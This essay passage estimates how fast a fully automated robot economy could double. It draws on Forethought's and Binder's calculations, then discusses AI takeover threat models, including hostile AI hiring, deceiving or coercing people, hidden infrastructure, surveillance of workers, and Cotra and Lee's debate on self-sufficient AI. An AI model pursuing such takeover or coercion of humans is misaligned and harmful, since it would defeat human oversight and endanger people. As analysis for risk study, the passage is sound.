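In the second stage, robots replace the people. A set of factories would make the parts for machines that make other machines, until together they could reproduce the whole set, without any single robot copying itself. Forethought estimates that the number of robots might then double in about a year, with current physical technology and plentiful AI labour to control it.

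One of its two estimates compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital such as buildings and machinery. (Forethought's text has billions, a slip that does not affect the ratio.)

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2 years

If factories made only more factories, they could double in about two years. Forethought assumes that better management by AI would shorten this by a factor of two to four. It leaves out the cost of human labour, roughly half the total, reasoning that automated factories could run day and night.

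The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that can do any physical task as well as a person. It costs $100,000 to make and does $240,000 worth of work a year, because it works three times as many hours as a person and twice as productively. It would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because the robots would also have to build new factories quickly, then shortens it to about a year by removing the cost of human office work. The same appendix later refers to "a few years", so the one-year figure is better read as an order of magnitude than as a forecast.

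In a third stage, very small machines would build things at the scale of atoms, and doubling might take only days or weeks. Forethought bases this estimate on how fast living things multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This shows that fast reproduction is physically possible, but it is little evidence about whether anyone could design machines that reproduce that fast and can also build a power station.

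### A check from input-output tables

Binder reaches a similar figure for the second stage by a more careful method. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steelmaking, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and making machinery needs steel. Binder combines tables covering 402 industries with data on the equipment each industry uses, and calculates how fast the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. With 2017 production methods and no human labour, output would double roughly every year.

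The robots themselves would hardly affect this rate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the fuller version of the calculation, a $30,000 humanoid that replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy takes far longer to double because it also has to reproduce its steelworks, power plants and buildings, which would take up most of the doubling time even if labour were free.

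The speed of growth depends on several assumptions. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive and factories ran only as many hours as they do now, doubling would take just over two years. If half of all output went to people instead of new machines, it would take about 20 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates four to eight months if producers also changed their methods to suit fast growth. A reader commenting on the first part argued that chip factories could delay growth because they are complex and take a long time to build. Binder's series treats chips as too small a share of the capital to matter much, but Binder conceded that there might be a bottleneck hidden within a larger industry.

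Present-day economies would also need time to shift toward making robots, because most of their output is consumer goods and services and they have few of the machine tools needed. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more years to double again.

Today's growth is far slower. At 9% a year, the operational stock of industrial robots doubles in about eight years:

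ln 2 ÷ ln 1.09 ≈ 8.0 years

The stock has been growing faster than that on average, since it more than doubled in the past seven years. If it kept growing at 9%, the 5 million robots of 2025 would become about 12 million in ten years. If it doubled every year, they would become about 5 billion. The difference shows how much growth depends on full automation. It does not show that the Federation's forecasts are too low, because the Federation expects installations to rise to 806,000 in 2029 in an economy where people still build the robots and decide how many to buy, while Forethought and Binder describe an economy that no longer needs people to do so.

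Full automation is therefore the assumption that matters most. Binder acknowledges this and argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. Those economists may be right. The input-output tables describe what industries need, so they can't show what AI systems will be able to do.

### Digging, hauling and palletizing in a robot economy

Excavators would matter more in such an economy than they do now. Binder lists self-driving excavators and cranes among that economy's main workers, alongside robot arms in factories and on mobile bases. Every new factory, mine and power line needs earth moved, and in the calculations, buildings and other structures make up roughly half of the capital that a fast-growing economy has to reproduce.

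Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would barely slow growth. But mines supply all the metal, which makes the work of driverless haul trucks essential. Oil is a more serious constraint. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. A growing fleet of diesel excavators would therefore have to switch to electricity or synthetic fuel.

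Palletizing would probably matter less. The fastest-growing economy would make machinery, materials and energy, with few of the groceries and household goods that palletizers mostly stack. Factories would still send one another parts in boxes and cement in bags, but a system designed entirely for machines might use reusable containers or continuous conveyors instead. Stretch wrappers would be needed even less.

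A hostile AI would therefore gain much more from construction machinery and adaptable arms than from more of today's palletizing robots. Forethought expects that a faster industrial explosion would let AI systems overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure.

### Does a takeover need robots?

An AI system could hire, deceive or threaten people instead of using robots, which are far less numerous and versatile. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even with only roughly human abilities, AI systems could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would have the advantage if they worked together.

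The usual reply is that AI systems still depend on people to keep the power on. AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone today would therefore also doom itself. According to The Sociable's account of a RAND report on human extinction, an AI system would need four things to wipe out humanity, including the ability to survive without human maintainers.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that an AI system would need robots and might build what it needed in about a year, perhaps underground. This hidden infrastructure would probably have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, according to the paper. Such fast growth is hard to believe, because Binder calculates that energy production would take about four years to double even with everyone's help and no need for secrecy.

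These replies are about extinction, but takeover also includes cases where people survive. Robots are not strictly necessary for that kind of takeover, because an AI system could have the people it ruled maintain its power plants. Human dictators also need other people's cooperation, and some have stayed in power for decades because they punish individuals who stop working and it is hard for everyone to stop at once. An AI system that watched its workers through cameras might make it even harder for them to stop together.

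But control also has to last, and AI systems that depended on people could lose it if those people stopped cooperating. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposes that AI systems would no longer face this problem once they could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. They would need to run their own mines, chip factories, power plants and repair shops. In her debate with Lee, Cotra thought AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate was 50 years.

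Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots' bodies and about practical knowledge. Cotra thinks humanoids are of little use mainly because their software is poor, so better AI could make existing designs useful. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, and he thinks durability may be an even larger obstacle, because a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week cannot replace a person who can work for decades. He also argues that running a chip factory depends heavily on knowledge its staff have never written down. Cotra answers that firms have good reason to train AI systems on that knowledge, and that capable systems could recover the rest by trial and error.

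Cotra and Lee also considered a weaker milestone, in which AI systems still need some people but tell them exactly what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people were willing, which he doubts. He doesn't think a thousand people would be enough, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread across the world, and each may need a person there for the 1% of the work that a robot can't do.

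Binder points out that if robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers they replaced could do the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This holds in an economy whose workers want their wages, but a hostile AI would be relying on the people it had displaced, and they could stop the other 19 tasks by refusing to do the last one.

Cotra wants researchers to estimate how many people AI systems currently depend on and to track the number over time. She guesses it is tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI system might be able to coerce that many people or find enough willing helpers. Each driverless excavator lowers the number by the few drivers who would have worked its shifts, but people are still needed to refuel it, mend its hoses and make its parts until machines can do those jobs too.
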